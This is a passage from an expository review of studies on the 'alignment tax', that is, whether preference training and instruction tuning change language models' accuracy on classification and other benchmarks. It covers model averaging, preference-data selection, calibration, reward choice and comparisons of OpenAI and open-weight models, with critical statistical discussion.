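Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, commonsense reasoning and text completion, none of which is a classification task. Small models lost a good deal of accuracy after preference training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained accuracy when the prompt contained no solved examples and stayed about level when it did. The researchers call the gains "alignment bonuses".

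There are two reasons to be careful about the role of model size. The crowdworkers had mostly talked to 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data resembled what a large model would write and may have suited small models poorly. The questions also listed the possible answers, which tended to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones. This format alone cannot explain a difference between two models of the same size, but it could make that difference easier or harder to see.

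In programming, too, preference training hurt small models and helped large ones, even though the crowdworkers' conversations contained hardly any code. The gains were modest, and putting a few examples of code in the base model's prompt worked slightly better than preference training. Preference training seems here to have made an existing ability easier to use, much as it did with SST when the prompt contained no solved examples.

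Bai and colleagues also describe a problem that could affect label scoring. After preference training, a model concentrates its probability on fewer replies, and the replies that a test compares may all become very unlikely. When they asked models to continue "The CEO was a", the trained models were less than a tenth as likely as the others to use a gendered word such as "father". They concluded that noise would probably dominate comparisons between such words, and changed the test. For example, if training reduces the probabilities of the labels "positive" and "negative" from about 0.1 each to about 0.001, because the model is now more likely to start with a full sentence, then the higher of the two may be a poor guide to how the model would classify the snippet in its own words.

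Bai and colleagues warn that results from small models alone could mislead researchers about large ones. OpenAI's SST scores fit this warning, since they fell at 1.3 and 6 billion parameters but not at 175 billion. Most academic experiments use models with three to eight billion parameters. Both companies' results suggest that losses are larger in that range than in the biggest models.

### Averaging the models before and after training

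*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked the losses as preference training progressed. This team, which is not the one that studied learning rates, worked mainly with OpenLLaMA-3B, a base model with three billion parameters. They first instruction-tuned it on conversations that users had shared from a chatbot, then trained it on Anthropic's preference data.

Their main method was simpler than PPO. The model generated several replies to each prompt, a reward model selected the best one, and the researchers trained the model on these replies as if they were human-written examples. They then repeated the cycle with the improved model. They measured performance losses relative to the instruction-tuned model, not the base model, so the results isolate the effect of preference training but do not show whether the final model is worse than its base.

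As the reward rose, scores in translation and reading comprehension fell steadily. Scores on multiple-choice tests of common sense and science rose at first and then fell. None of these tests is a classification task, but the pattern shows that the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, can depend on when training stops.

Lin and colleagues then compared ways to reduce the losses. These included stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone. Each method preserved more of the old abilities but gave up some of the reward. The best compromise in nearly all comparisons was model averaging, which needs no further training:

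θ_average = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

Here θ_before and θ_after are the parameters of the instruction-tuned model before and after preference training, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If a parameter was 0.40 before preference training and 0.60 after it, α = 0.25 gives 0.45. Repeating this for every parameter produces a new model, and a larger α makes it more like the preference-trained model. The calculation needs only the two sets of parameters, so it also works with models that companies have released.

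It is not obvious that averaging two models' parameters should work, because a model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its parameters. Lin and colleagues offer an explanation based on features, the clues in a text that a model relies on. In their simplified mathematical model of a classifier, each feature fails with some probability. Two models trained differently may rely on partly different features, and their average can use both sets, which helps in much the same way as taking a majority vote. If each clue is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three clues is wrong 10.4% of the time and a majority of five is wrong 5.8% of the time.

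If this explanation is right, averaging should help most where two tasks can share features. The early layers of a language model are a plausible place, since nearly every task needs a good representation of words. When Lin and colleagues averaged only these layers, both the reward and the language test scores improved. They then developed a method that sets a separate α for each of several parts of the model, which gave an even better compromise between the two. They found similar benefits with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and with other training methods.

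They also tried PPO-ptx, OpenAI's approach of mixing in original training text. Even with four times as much of this text as preference data, the approach did worse than averaging on two of three sets of tests. They suggest that the sample, about 0.01% of the original data, was too small to cover everything the model had learned. This doesn't contradict the InstructGPT results, because OpenAI did not compare its method with averaging and used a larger ratio of ordinary text. But it suggests that PPO-ptx's success may not carry over to every model and training method.

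### Choosing the preference data

Other researchers have examined whether the preference data causes the losses. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's data. The models' developers had already applied instruction tuning and preference training to both, so the experiment measures the effect of a further round.

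They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, it reduces

loss = −log σ(βm), where m = log( P_new(y₁ | x) / P_old(y₁ | x) ) − log( P_new(y₂ | x) / P_old(y₂ | x) )

The number m is the change in the preferred response's log probability during training minus the change in the rejected response's. If the preferred response has become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, m is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. As in reward-model training, the loss falls as the difference grows.

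Kim and colleagues suspected that some preference pairs do more damage than others. A large gap between the average log-probabilities per token that the starting model gives to the two responses is one sign of risk. The model learns little from a pair if the preferred response already has a much higher average, and learning the pair requires a large change to the model's parameters if the other response does.

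Another sign of risk is a large difference in length. Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, m has two parts:

m = (average change per token) × (difference in length) + (difference in change per token) × (average length)

When one response has 200 tokens and the other 50, the first part can dominate, and the model may learn mostly about length. A third measure compares the vocabulary of each pair with the vocabulary of general test material.

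To check these ideas, Kim and colleagues divided the data into fifths by each measure and trained a separate Llama model on each fifth. They measured general ability as the average score on five tests, covering knowledge, science questions, instruction following, programming and mathematics. None of these was a classification task. Training on the fifth with the least risky probability gaps lowered the average by 0.08 points, compared with 3.48 for the riskiest fifth. When the data were divided by length, the least risky fifth lowered it by 0.38 points and the riskiest by 2.19. Similarity of vocabulary was not clearly related to the loss of ability, but the models learned less about people's preferences from pairs that resembled the general material.

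The selection method combines the three measures and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest risk. The results below are for harmlessness training with Llama. Preference accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability.

| Training data | General ability | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.86 | 45.25 |
| All pairs | 71.44 | 53.92 |
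| Random 5% | 75.78 | 52.25 |
| Selected 5% | 75.93 | 56.07 |

Training on all the pairs lowered general ability by 5.42 points, while training on the selected pairs lowered it by 0.93. But training on a random 5% lowered it by only 1.08, so almost all of the improvement came from using less data. Selection mattered more for preference accuracy, which was higher with the selected pairs than with the random sample or the full dataset. With Qwen, general ability fell by 1.49 points on all pairs, 0.70 on a random sample and 0.13 on the selected pairs, so selection accounted for a larger share of the improvement.

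Bekbayev and colleagues' refusal experiment lacked a control like the random sample. The random sample's result also fits Lin and colleagues' finding that losses grow as preference training continues. However, both studies used Anthropic's conversations, and their agreement would be stronger evidence if it also held for other preference data.

### Confidence can change while accuracy stays the same

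Preference training changes a model's probabilities but does not always change its answers. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tracked accuracy and calibration through the stages of tuning, starting from LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta.

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 0.8. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

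ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × | accuracy of the group − average confidence of the group |

Suppose a model labels 100 snippets, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6, and gets 48 of the first group and 24 of the second right. The first group is overconfident by 0.1 and the second is perfectly calibrated, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. If tuning raises the two confidences to 0.98 and 0.80 but changes no labels, the ECE rises to about 0.19 while accuracy stays at 72%.

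Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy stayed generally stable after instruction tuning, with some variation between datasets and training methods, but calibration usually got worse. It worsened most when they trained all the parameters on Alpaca, whose examples were written by another language model. It worsened less with conversations written by volunteers, and less still with LoRA. A further stage of reinforcement learning, with rewards based on GPT-4's rankings of replies, did not make calibration significantly worse.

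The evidence for that last result is weaker than for the others. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the reinforcement learning to save computing power, and their experiments show that LoRA limits damage to calibration. They also applied reinforcement learning only to a model that training on Alpaca had already made overconfident. More intensive preference training of a better calibrated model might have a larger effect.

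The tests were next-token prediction on ordinary text, completion of factual statements from Wikipedia, and MMLU's exam questions. None is a classification task, so the stable accuracy is only indirect evidence about classification. Poorer calibration could still matter when a model is used to label text. If someone accepts every label with a confidence above 0.9 and checks the rest by hand, an overconfident model will let more mistakes through, even if its overall accuracy is unchanged.

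### The choice of reward

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, varied the reward, whereas the experiments so far mostly vary the model, the data or the amount of training. They trained one instruction-tuned model with PPO to maximise either the score of an existing reward model or a simple formula of their own. One formula rewarded only length, at one point per hundred words. Others also penalised repetition and rewarded relevance to the request.

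For open-ended requests, such as how to make a good first impression, their final formula rewarded long, relevant replies without repetition. For closed questions, such as how many films a series has, it dropped the reward for length and rewarded similarity to a reference answer. GPT-4 classified the requests as open-ended or closed, and the researchers agreed with about 83% of its classifications in a sample of 100.

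The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's replies to those of a reference model, and each model's score on Super-NaturalInstructions (SuperNI), a collection of language tasks with written instructions.

| Reward | Preferred by GPT-4 (%) | SuperNI |
|---|---|---|
| None (instruction-tuned model) | 23.2 | 34.9 |
| UltraRM-13B (reward model) | 34.1 | 28.8 |
| StarlingRM-34B (reward model) | 44.0 | 17.3 |
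| Length only | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| Length, without repetition | 41.6 | 13.1 |
| Length, relevance, without repetition | 41.5 | 22.6 |
| Different rewards for open and closed requests | 37.2 | 34.9 |
| The same, with request types assigned at random | 34.8 | 28.4 |

The model that GPT-4 rated highest had lost half of its SuperNI score. Kim and Seo call this a severe alignment tax, but it is hard to tell how much ability the model lost, because the scoring method gives longer replies lower scores even when they contain the correct label. SuperNI is scored with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a reply shares with the reference answer, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent. If the correct label is "negative", the one-word reply "negative" scores 1. "The review is negative" has a precision of 1/4 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.40. A twenty-word reply with the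 same label scores about 0.10.

A reward for length would therefore lower the SuperNI score even if the model got every label right. Kim and Seo did not report the share of correct answers, so their results cannot distinguish longer replies from wrong labels. Either would be a problem for a program that expects a bare label, but only wrong labels reduce accuracy.

The comparison between rewards is more informative, because it indicates that preference training need not make a model worse at giving short, fixed answers. The formula that treated closed questions separately kept the full SuperNI score and still made the replies more popular. When Kim and Seo assigned the request types at random, the score fell to 28.4, so the benefit depended on applying the right reward to each request. The method also needs reference answers for the closed questions, which ordinary comparisons between two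 replies do not provide.

Reinforcement learning can also teach classification directly. *GenCLS++* (2025) tested this on EIC, a dataset in which the model compares a sentence before and after an edit and labels the purpose of the change. It applied reinforcement learning to four models: a base model, one tuned to give labels alone, one tuned to give labels with written reasoning, and one tuned first on labels and then on reasoning. Classification improved in all four. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always lower accuracy, and the losses after preference training probably have more to do with what that training rewards.

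*GenCLS++* chose EIC because it seemed to require more reasoning than most classification tasks, but written reasoning helped less than expected. In supervised tuning, models that gave the label first were more accurate than models that reasoned first. During reinforcement learning, the models appeared to learn that answering directly was enough. *GenCLS++* trained and tested these models on the same task, so the gains do not show how reinforcement learning on one classification task affects accuracy on others.

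## Comparisons of successive OpenAI models

Outside researchers could not reproduce OpenAI's training of its largest models, so many studied tuning by comparing the models the company sold access to. GPT-3 is much larger than the models in most academic experiments, but OpenAI disclosed little about what it changed between models.

### Six models from davinci to gpt-3.5-turbo

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested six models that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2023, all now several generations old. The table shows how OpenAI made each model and how many items from each dataset the researchers used to test it.

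| Model | Made from | Training | Items per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | – | Text prediction (the base version of GPT-3) | 100 |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | Supervised tuning | Up to 1,000 |
| code-davinci-002 | A descendant of GPT-3 | Text prediction on ordinary text and program code | 100 |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Supervised tuning | Up to 1,000 |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | RLHF, using PPO | All |
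| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | Further tuning for chat | All |

The supervised tuning used responses written by people and model responses that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. It therefore drew on human judgements, but it used no reward model or reinforcement learning. OpenAI introduced those with text-davinci-003, using much the same method as for InstructGPT.

The 21 datasets cover nine tasks, five of which are classification tasks: judging the sentiment of a whole review, judging the sentiment towards one aspect of a product (such as a laptop's battery), natural language inference, paraphrase detection, and choosing from a list how two things named in a sentence are related. The other four are reading comprehension, finding names in a text, tagging words by part of speech, and working out what a pronoun refers to.

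Ye and colleagues took each label from the model's written reply. They tried many prompts, kept the three that worked best for each dataset, and averaged their scores. They did this with zero, one and three solved examples in the prompt.

### The ranking depends on the task and the prompt

The next table shows accuracy in per cent on five of the classification datasets. OpenAI made three of the four models from the untuned one, code-davinci-002. MRPC and QQP test paraphrase detection, and MNLI tests natural language inference. QQP uses pairs of questions from the website Quora.

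| Dataset | Solved examples | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop reviews | 0 | 92.9 | 86.4 | 83.8 | 85.6 |
| Laptop reviews | 3 | 97.0 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 90.8 |
| IMDB | 0 | 88.7 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| IMDB | 3 | 84.7 | 87.3 | 85.7 | 88.6 |
| MRPC | 0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 70.2 | 73.6 |
| MRPC | 3 | 84.5 | 72.7 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| QQP | 0 | 37.7 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 79.2 |
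| QQP | 3 | 79.0 | 80.3 | 83.0 | 80.7 |
| MNLI | 0 | 48.4 | 52.6 | 64.3 | 69.0 |
| MNLI | 3 | 75.0 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 69.0 |

The untuned model had the highest score on laptop reviews in both settings, and on MRPC and MNLI with three examples. It had the lowest score in the other six rows.

Adding solved examples to the prompt often changed the models' ranking. On QQP, text-davinci-003 led the untuned model by 43 points without examples but by only four with three examples. The untuned model scored 37.7% without examples, below the 50% or so expected from guessing, so it probably had not inferred the task and gave the same answer to most pairs. On MNLI, gpt-3.5-turbo led the untuned model by almost 21 points without examples but trailed it by six with three.

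On IMDB, whether the untuned model was more accurate than gpt-3.5-turbo depended on the number of examples. With one example, the untuned model scored 94.7%, the best result of the four models and seven points above gpt-3.5-turbo. With three, it scored 84.7%, the worst result and four points below gpt-3.5-turbo.

Results for davinci, the oldest model, show how much measured accuracy depends on the form of the answer. On restaurant reviews without examples, only 13 of its 100 replies contained a usable label, and its accuracy was 10%. With three examples, all 100 replies were usable and 99 were correct. When Ye and colleagues removed the word "Answer" from the end of their zero-shot prompts, the share of usable replies on MRPC fell from 100% to zero.

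### How much 100 items can show

Ye and colleagues tested the two untuned models on only 100 items per dataset because OpenAI limited how fast they could send requests. They write that the small samples do not affect the overall trend, but a simple calculation shows that they affect many of the individual comparisons.

If a model's true accuracy is p and the researcher picks n items at random, the score will fall within the following distance of p about 95% of the time:

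margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is 7.8 points with 100 items and 2.5 points with 1,000. If two models are tested on separate samples, the margin of error for the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squared margins.

The table below applies this to the step from code-davinci-002 to text-davinci-002, the closest the study has to a matched pair. A negative number means the tuned model was less accurate.

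| Dataset | Change without examples | Change with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop reviews | −6.5 ± 6.3 | −11.6 ± 5.1 |
| IMDB | +3.3 ± 6.4 | +2.6 ± 7.4 |
| MRPC | +2.7 ± 9.4 | −11.8 ± 7.6 |
| QQP | +25.3 ± 10.0 | +1.3 ± 8.4 |
| MNLI | +4.2 ± 10.3 | −4.7 ± 8.9 |

Six of the ten changes are smaller than their margins and could be due to chance. The other four are a large gain on QQP without examples, a loss on MRPC with three examples, and losses on laptop reviews in both settings. The smaller of the two laptop-review losses only just exceeds its margin.

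Even these losses may not be real, because the calculation assumes that the 100 items were as hard as the rest, and the laptop items may have been easier. The original davinci, which had no tuning, scored 96% on its 100 laptop reviews with three examples. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023), a companion study from an overlapping team, reports lower scores for classifiers trained specifically for such reviews. Four versions of BERT, a small language model usually trained for one task at a time, scored between 82% and 84%, and a commercial service from Microsoft scored 92%. Davinci may have beaten all of them after seeing three examples, but an easy sample seems at least as likely.

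The untuned model's unrounded MRPC score, 84.48%, cannot be an average over three prompts with 100 items each, because such an average must end in .00, .33 or .67. The researchers may have left out replies from which they could not read a label, in which case the score covers only the pairs that the model answered clearly. For davinci, they counted such replies as wrong.

Testing every model on the same 100 items would have dealt with the first problem. That would be hard now because OpenAI has replaced the original *davinci* with a different base model, *davinci-002*.

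### Whether alignment caused the losses

Ye and colleagues conclude that aligning models with people "to some extent impairs" the models' performance on certain tasks, and they connect this with the alignment tax that Ouyang and colleagues described. In their abstract, they attribute the impairment particularly to RLHF.

However, the largest apparent losses came before OpenAI used RLHF on these models. Between code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, a step that consisted of supervised tuning, accuracy with three examples fell from 97.0% to 85.4% on laptop reviews and from 84.5% to 72.7% on MRPC. If the losses are real, they are evidence about that kind of tuning, not about reinforcement learning.

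The step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, which introduced RLHF, had mixed results. With three examples in the prompt, accuracy changed by +0.5 points on laptop reviews, −1.6 on IMDB, −4.2 on MRPC, +2.7 on QQP and +1.8 on MNLI. Without examples, it rose by 18 points on QQP and almost 12 on MNLI, and fell by less than three points on each of the other datasets. Ye and colleagues' statement that text-davinci-003 is worse than its predecessor at detecting paraphrases is true only of MRPC. On QQP, the larger of the two paraphrase datasets, the newer model did better with any number of examples.

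The MRPC result is also weak evidence. With three examples, text-davinci-003's score had a standard deviation of about ten points across prompts, far more than the 4.2-point loss. About two thirds of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "yes" would score roughly 67%. The tuned models scored between 68.5% and 72.7%, so none showed much skill at this task.

Supervised tuning of the original davinci had similarly mixed results. With three examples, the tuned text-davinci-001 scored lower than davinci on laptop reviews (83.3% against 96%), MRPC (53.8% against 68%) and QQP (65.2% against 70%). It scored higher on IMDB (91.1% against 85%) and MNLI (48.8% against 34%, which is about chance). The davinci scores again come from only 100 items per dataset.

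Ye and colleagues suggest that gpt-3.5-turbo's weaker results on some tasks may be due to a smaller model size. This is conjecture, because OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size, and its price, a tenth of text-davinci-003's, could also reflect more efficient operation. gpt-3.5-turbo did not show a general loss of classification accuracy. It scored higher than text-davinci-003 on laptop reviews and MRPC and lower on QQP, both with and without examples in the prompt. It was worse at identifying how two things in a sentence are related, with an F1 of 14.8 against 20.4 without examples, but all the models did badly on that task. Its largest deficit was in reading comprehension, where it tended to reply in full sentences that the scoring program marked down.

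The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one in its abstract. Newer OpenAI models were not always better at classification than older ones. The untuned model may have been more accurate on some datasets when the prompt contained examples, but the samples are too small and the results too uncertain to show how much tuning lowered accuracy.

### Altered texts and unexpected labels

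Tuning could also affect how well a model handles unusual inputs. Chen, Ye and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 on the same 21 datasets, using about 116,000 test items and 66 kinds of automatic text changes. Its average performance fell by up to 35.74% on natural language inference and up to 43.59% on sentiment analysis.

One of these changes reverses a laptop review's opinion of the chosen aspect. If the original review praised the battery, the altered one criticises it, and the correct label changes from positive to negative. Without examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003's accuracy fell from 83.6% on the original reviews to 47.0% on the altered ones.

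The companion study has no base model, but Ye and colleagues made the same change in tests that included one. The untuned code-davinci-002 fell from 93.2% to 58.6%, a loss of 35 points, while text-davinci-003 lost 37 and a basic version of BERT lost 38. Since the untuned and tuned models lost about the same amount, there is little reason to attribute this weakness to tuning. With three examples, text-davinci-003 lost less than the untuned model, 27 points against 33.

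The GPT models were sometimes less fragile than small classifiers. In another test, the researchers took pairs of MRPC sentences with the same meaning and replaced a number in one sentence so that the meanings differed. Classifiers trained on MRPC often missed nearly all of these changes, while text-davinci-003 caught more than 97% of them when given three examples.

IMDB gives a more direct clue to how tuning could lower accuracy. The prompt asked for a positive or negative label, but text-davinci-003 often replied "neutral", which always counts as wrong. The share of neutral replies rose with the number of examples, and accuracy fell from 91.7% with one example to 85.7% with three. Chen, Ye and colleagues speculate that the model's tuning data included sentiment tasks with three labels. If so, tuning taught the model to use a label the prompt didn't offer, without necessarily making it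 worse at telling praise from complaint.

Ye and colleagues propose that alignment weakened the newer models' in-context learning, but that cannot be the whole explanation for the drop, because the untuned code-davinci-002 lost ten points between one and three examples. Prompt length may have contributed, since three film reviews make a very long prompt and the researchers found that shorter examples worked better.

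The two papers also report some of their shared results differently. For restaurant reviews, one paper lists text-davinci-002's score of 91.86% as the result without examples, while the other lists it as the result with one example. The scores on the original reviews are so similar in all settings that the mistake hardly matters there, but it is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from small differences.

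### GPT-3 and ChatGPT as annotators

*Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2022) appears to show that ChatGPT was about as accurate as its predecessor, text-davinci-003 (called GPT-3 in the paper). Both models labelled 3,000 film-review snippets from SST-2 as positive or negative. Text-davinci-003 scored 87.75% and ChatGPT scored 87.31%.

These figures measure how well a BERT classifier trained on each model's labels did on new snippets, not how accurate the labels were. Ding and colleagues wanted to know whether a large model could produce training data for a small one. When text-davinci-003 labelled the 1,821 test snippets itself, it scored 95.77%, but the comparison has no corresponding figure for ChatGPT.

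Mistakes in the training labels lower BERT's score only slightly. Trained on 3,000 human labels, it scored 88.47%, only 0.7 points more than with text-davinci-003's labels. If text-davinci-003 was about as accurate on the training snippets as on the test snippets, roughly 4% of its labels were wrong, and those mistakes lowered BERT's score by less than a point. ChatGPT could therefore have been a few points less accurate than text-davinci-003 without this experiment detecting it. The difference of 0.44 points between the two BERT classifiers amounts to eight snippets.

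The result suggests that further tuning for chat did not seriously harm sentiment classification. Both models were tuned, however, so the result does not show how either compares with an untuned model.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known claim that an OpenAI model got worse concerns GPT-4. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, the models had to decide whether a number, such as 17077, is prime, with instructions to think step by step before answering yes or no. Finding the right answer takes arithmetic, so this is a test of mathematics rather than text classification, even though it has only two possible answers.

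The researchers published the first version of their paper in July 2023 and later revised the test. The two versions give very different numbers.

| Version of the paper | Numbers tested | Model | March accuracy | June accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 primes | GPT-4 | 97.6 | 2.4 |
| First | 500 primes | GPT-3.5 | 7.4 | 86.8 |
| Revised | 500 primes, 500 composites | GPT-4 | 84.0 | 51.1 |
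| Revised | 500 primes, 500 composites | GPT-3.5 | 49.6 | 76.2 |

Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opened with the fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many users thought the drop confirmed their impression that GPT-4 had declined. Some suspected that OpenAI had made the model worse to save money, which the company denied.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied within days in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), pointing out that all 500 numbers in the first version were prime. A model that always answers "yes" would therefore score 100% and one that always answers "no" would score 0%, although neither can tell whether a number is prime. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in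 the opposite direction. They concluded that all four models were equally bad at the task and that only their default answer had changed.

They explain this by distinguishing capability from behaviour. In their account, a model gets its capabilities from its original training, which is too expensive to repeat, while cheaper and more frequent tuning affects which of them it displays. A change in behaviour between March and June is therefore unsurprising, and a failed answer does not prove that the model has lost a capability.

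The revised version of the paper tests GPT-4 on equal numbers of primes and composites, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. GPT-4's accuracy still fell by 33 points from March to June. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, as Narayanan and Kapoor had found, but the March version now seemed fairly good at the task.

The choice of composite numbers probably accounts for much of this disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of those end in 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8. Someone who called every number with one of those endings composite and all others prime would get every prime and 67% of the composites right, for an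 overall accuracy of about 84%, the same as GPT-4's score in March.

A score of 84% is therefore no evidence of a more advanced ability, though this does not prove that GPT-4 relied on the last digit. Some of the paper's examples fit that explanation. The March version correctly rejected 16450 and 9175, which end in 0 and 5, but failed to notice that 4323 is divisible by 3. However, when the researchers read its answers for eight randomly chosen numbers, they found the reasoning mostly sound and the conclusion right in seven cases.

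The clearest change was that the June version of GPT-4 stopped writing out its reasoning. Its average reply to these questions shrank from 638 characters to four, even though the prompt still asked it to think step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor also observed this. To measure the effect, Chen, Zaharia and Zou repeated the test without asking for steps. The March version then scored 59.6% and the June version 50.5%, which narrowed the gap from 33 points to 9.

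A second mathematics test in the revised version shows this more clearly. The task was to count how many numbers in a short range are "happy", a property one can check by repeatedly adding up the squares of the digits. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without it, accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. The June version seems to have been no worse at answering directly, and to have lost accuracy because it no longer did the working the task requires.

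Whatever its cause, the loss was real for anyone who relied on the old prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the capability's survival is little comfort to such users if they have to find a new prompt to bring it out. But both versions of GPT-4 were tuned, so comparing them can't show whether tuning a base model lowers its accuracy.

A change in the default answer can also distort text classification results. On MRPC, davinci scored 32% without examples and 68% with three. The scores add up to 100%, as they would if the model had answered "no" to every pair in the first test and "yes" to every pair in the second. In that case, its accuracy would have more than doubled without the model getting any better at recognising paraphrases. Reporting accuracy separately for each label would reveal such a shift, because accuracy would rise on one label and fall on the other.

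## Comparisons of base and tuned versions of open-weight models

Meta, Mistral and several other developers publish the parameters of some of their models, often including both a base model and the tuned model made from it. Anyone with enough computing power can test both models on the same items. This avoids the two main weaknesses of the OpenAI comparisons, undisclosed model sizes and tests of only 100 items. But as with any matched pair, the results show only the combined effect of all the tuning.

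*Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 matched pairs of base and tuned models on 21 language tasks. The models range from one billion to about 140 billion parameters. Most of the team works at Bloomberg, a financial data company, and many of the tasks use financial text. Every prompt contained one to twenty solved examples, which removed the disadvantage that base models have in zero-shot tests.

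The base model had the higher average score in nine of the 18 pairs, and the tuned model did in the other nine. Over all 18 pairs, the tuned models scored about 0.3 points lower on average.

### Mixing a base model with its tuned version

İrsoy and colleagues also studied models between the base and tuned versions. Developers rarely release models from partway through tuning, so they made substitutes by averaging the parameters of each pair. Lin and colleagues had used averaging to limit losses from preference training, but here one of the two models has had no tuning. The parameters of each mixture are (1 − λ) × base + λ × tuned, so λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 the tuned model. William Fleshman and Benjamin Van Durme proposed this use of averaging in 2024 and named it partial adaptation.

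İrsoy and colleagues tested each pair at nine values of λ, from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth. The table shows average scores for eleven of the pairs. The last column compares the best mixture with the fully tuned model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat quality.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Best mixture | λ of the best mixture | Change in chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 51.9 | 50.5 | 52.8 | 5/8 | −4.35 |
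| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.64 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.81 |
| Llama-3 70B | 68.5 | 66.6 | 70.4 | 3/8 | −6.02 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 5/8 | −5.58 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 69.0 | 69.8 | 71.3 | 4/8 | −5.30 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.93 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 2/8 | −6.73 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 6/8 | −1.57 |
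| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 0 | – |
| OLMo 2 13B | 60.2 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 6/8 | −3.98 |

In all 18 pairs the highest average came at a λ below 1, and in every pair except Mixtral 8x22B a mixture beat both the base and the tuned model. The researchers picked the best of nine scores on the same items they report, which weakens this evidence. If all nine versions of every model were equally good and independent chance decided which scored highest, the peak would still fall below λ = 1 in all 18 pairs about 12% of the time. The size of the gains is more convincing. The best Llama-3 8B mixture scored 2.5 points above the better of the base and tuned models, which is hard to attribute to luck, though the gain for OLMo 2 13B was only 0.4 points.

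In the table, the tuned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 scored lower than their base models, but all five tuned models from Llama-3.1 onwards scored higher. The scores of Meta's base models hardly changed between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 (59.4 to 59.3 for the smaller model and 68.5 to 69.0 for the larger), while the tuned versions each improved by about three points. The reversal therefore probably came from better tuning rather than from changes in the base models. Similarly, between the first and third versions of Mistral 7B, the base model gained half a point and the tuned model gained 5.6.

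İrsoy and colleagues did not investigate what the developers had changed. They note that Meta averaged several saved versions of the model when making Llama-3.3, which may already have provided some of the benefit of mixing. Partial adaptation raised the tuned Llama-2 70B's score by 5.0 points but the tuned Llama-3.3 70B's by 1.4.

Larger models lost less in the OpenAI and Anthropic experiments, but not here. In all four Llama releases that the study tested at two sizes, the smaller tuned model did better relative to its base than the larger one did. For Llama-2, tuning lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 1.4 points and the 70-billion-parameter model's by 3.9. The companies may have tuned their large and small models differently, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of size, but they are evidence against a general rule that large models avoid losses.

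### The classification tasks

Only three of the 21 datasets are ordinary classification tasks. In FPB, the model labels the sentiment of a financial sentence, and in FiQA it labels the sentiment towards a target named in the question. Headline consists of several groups of classification questions about financial headlines. Every dataset has equal weight, so these three make up a seventh of the average. If tuning lowered the scores on all three by seven points and changed nothing else, the average would fall by one point.

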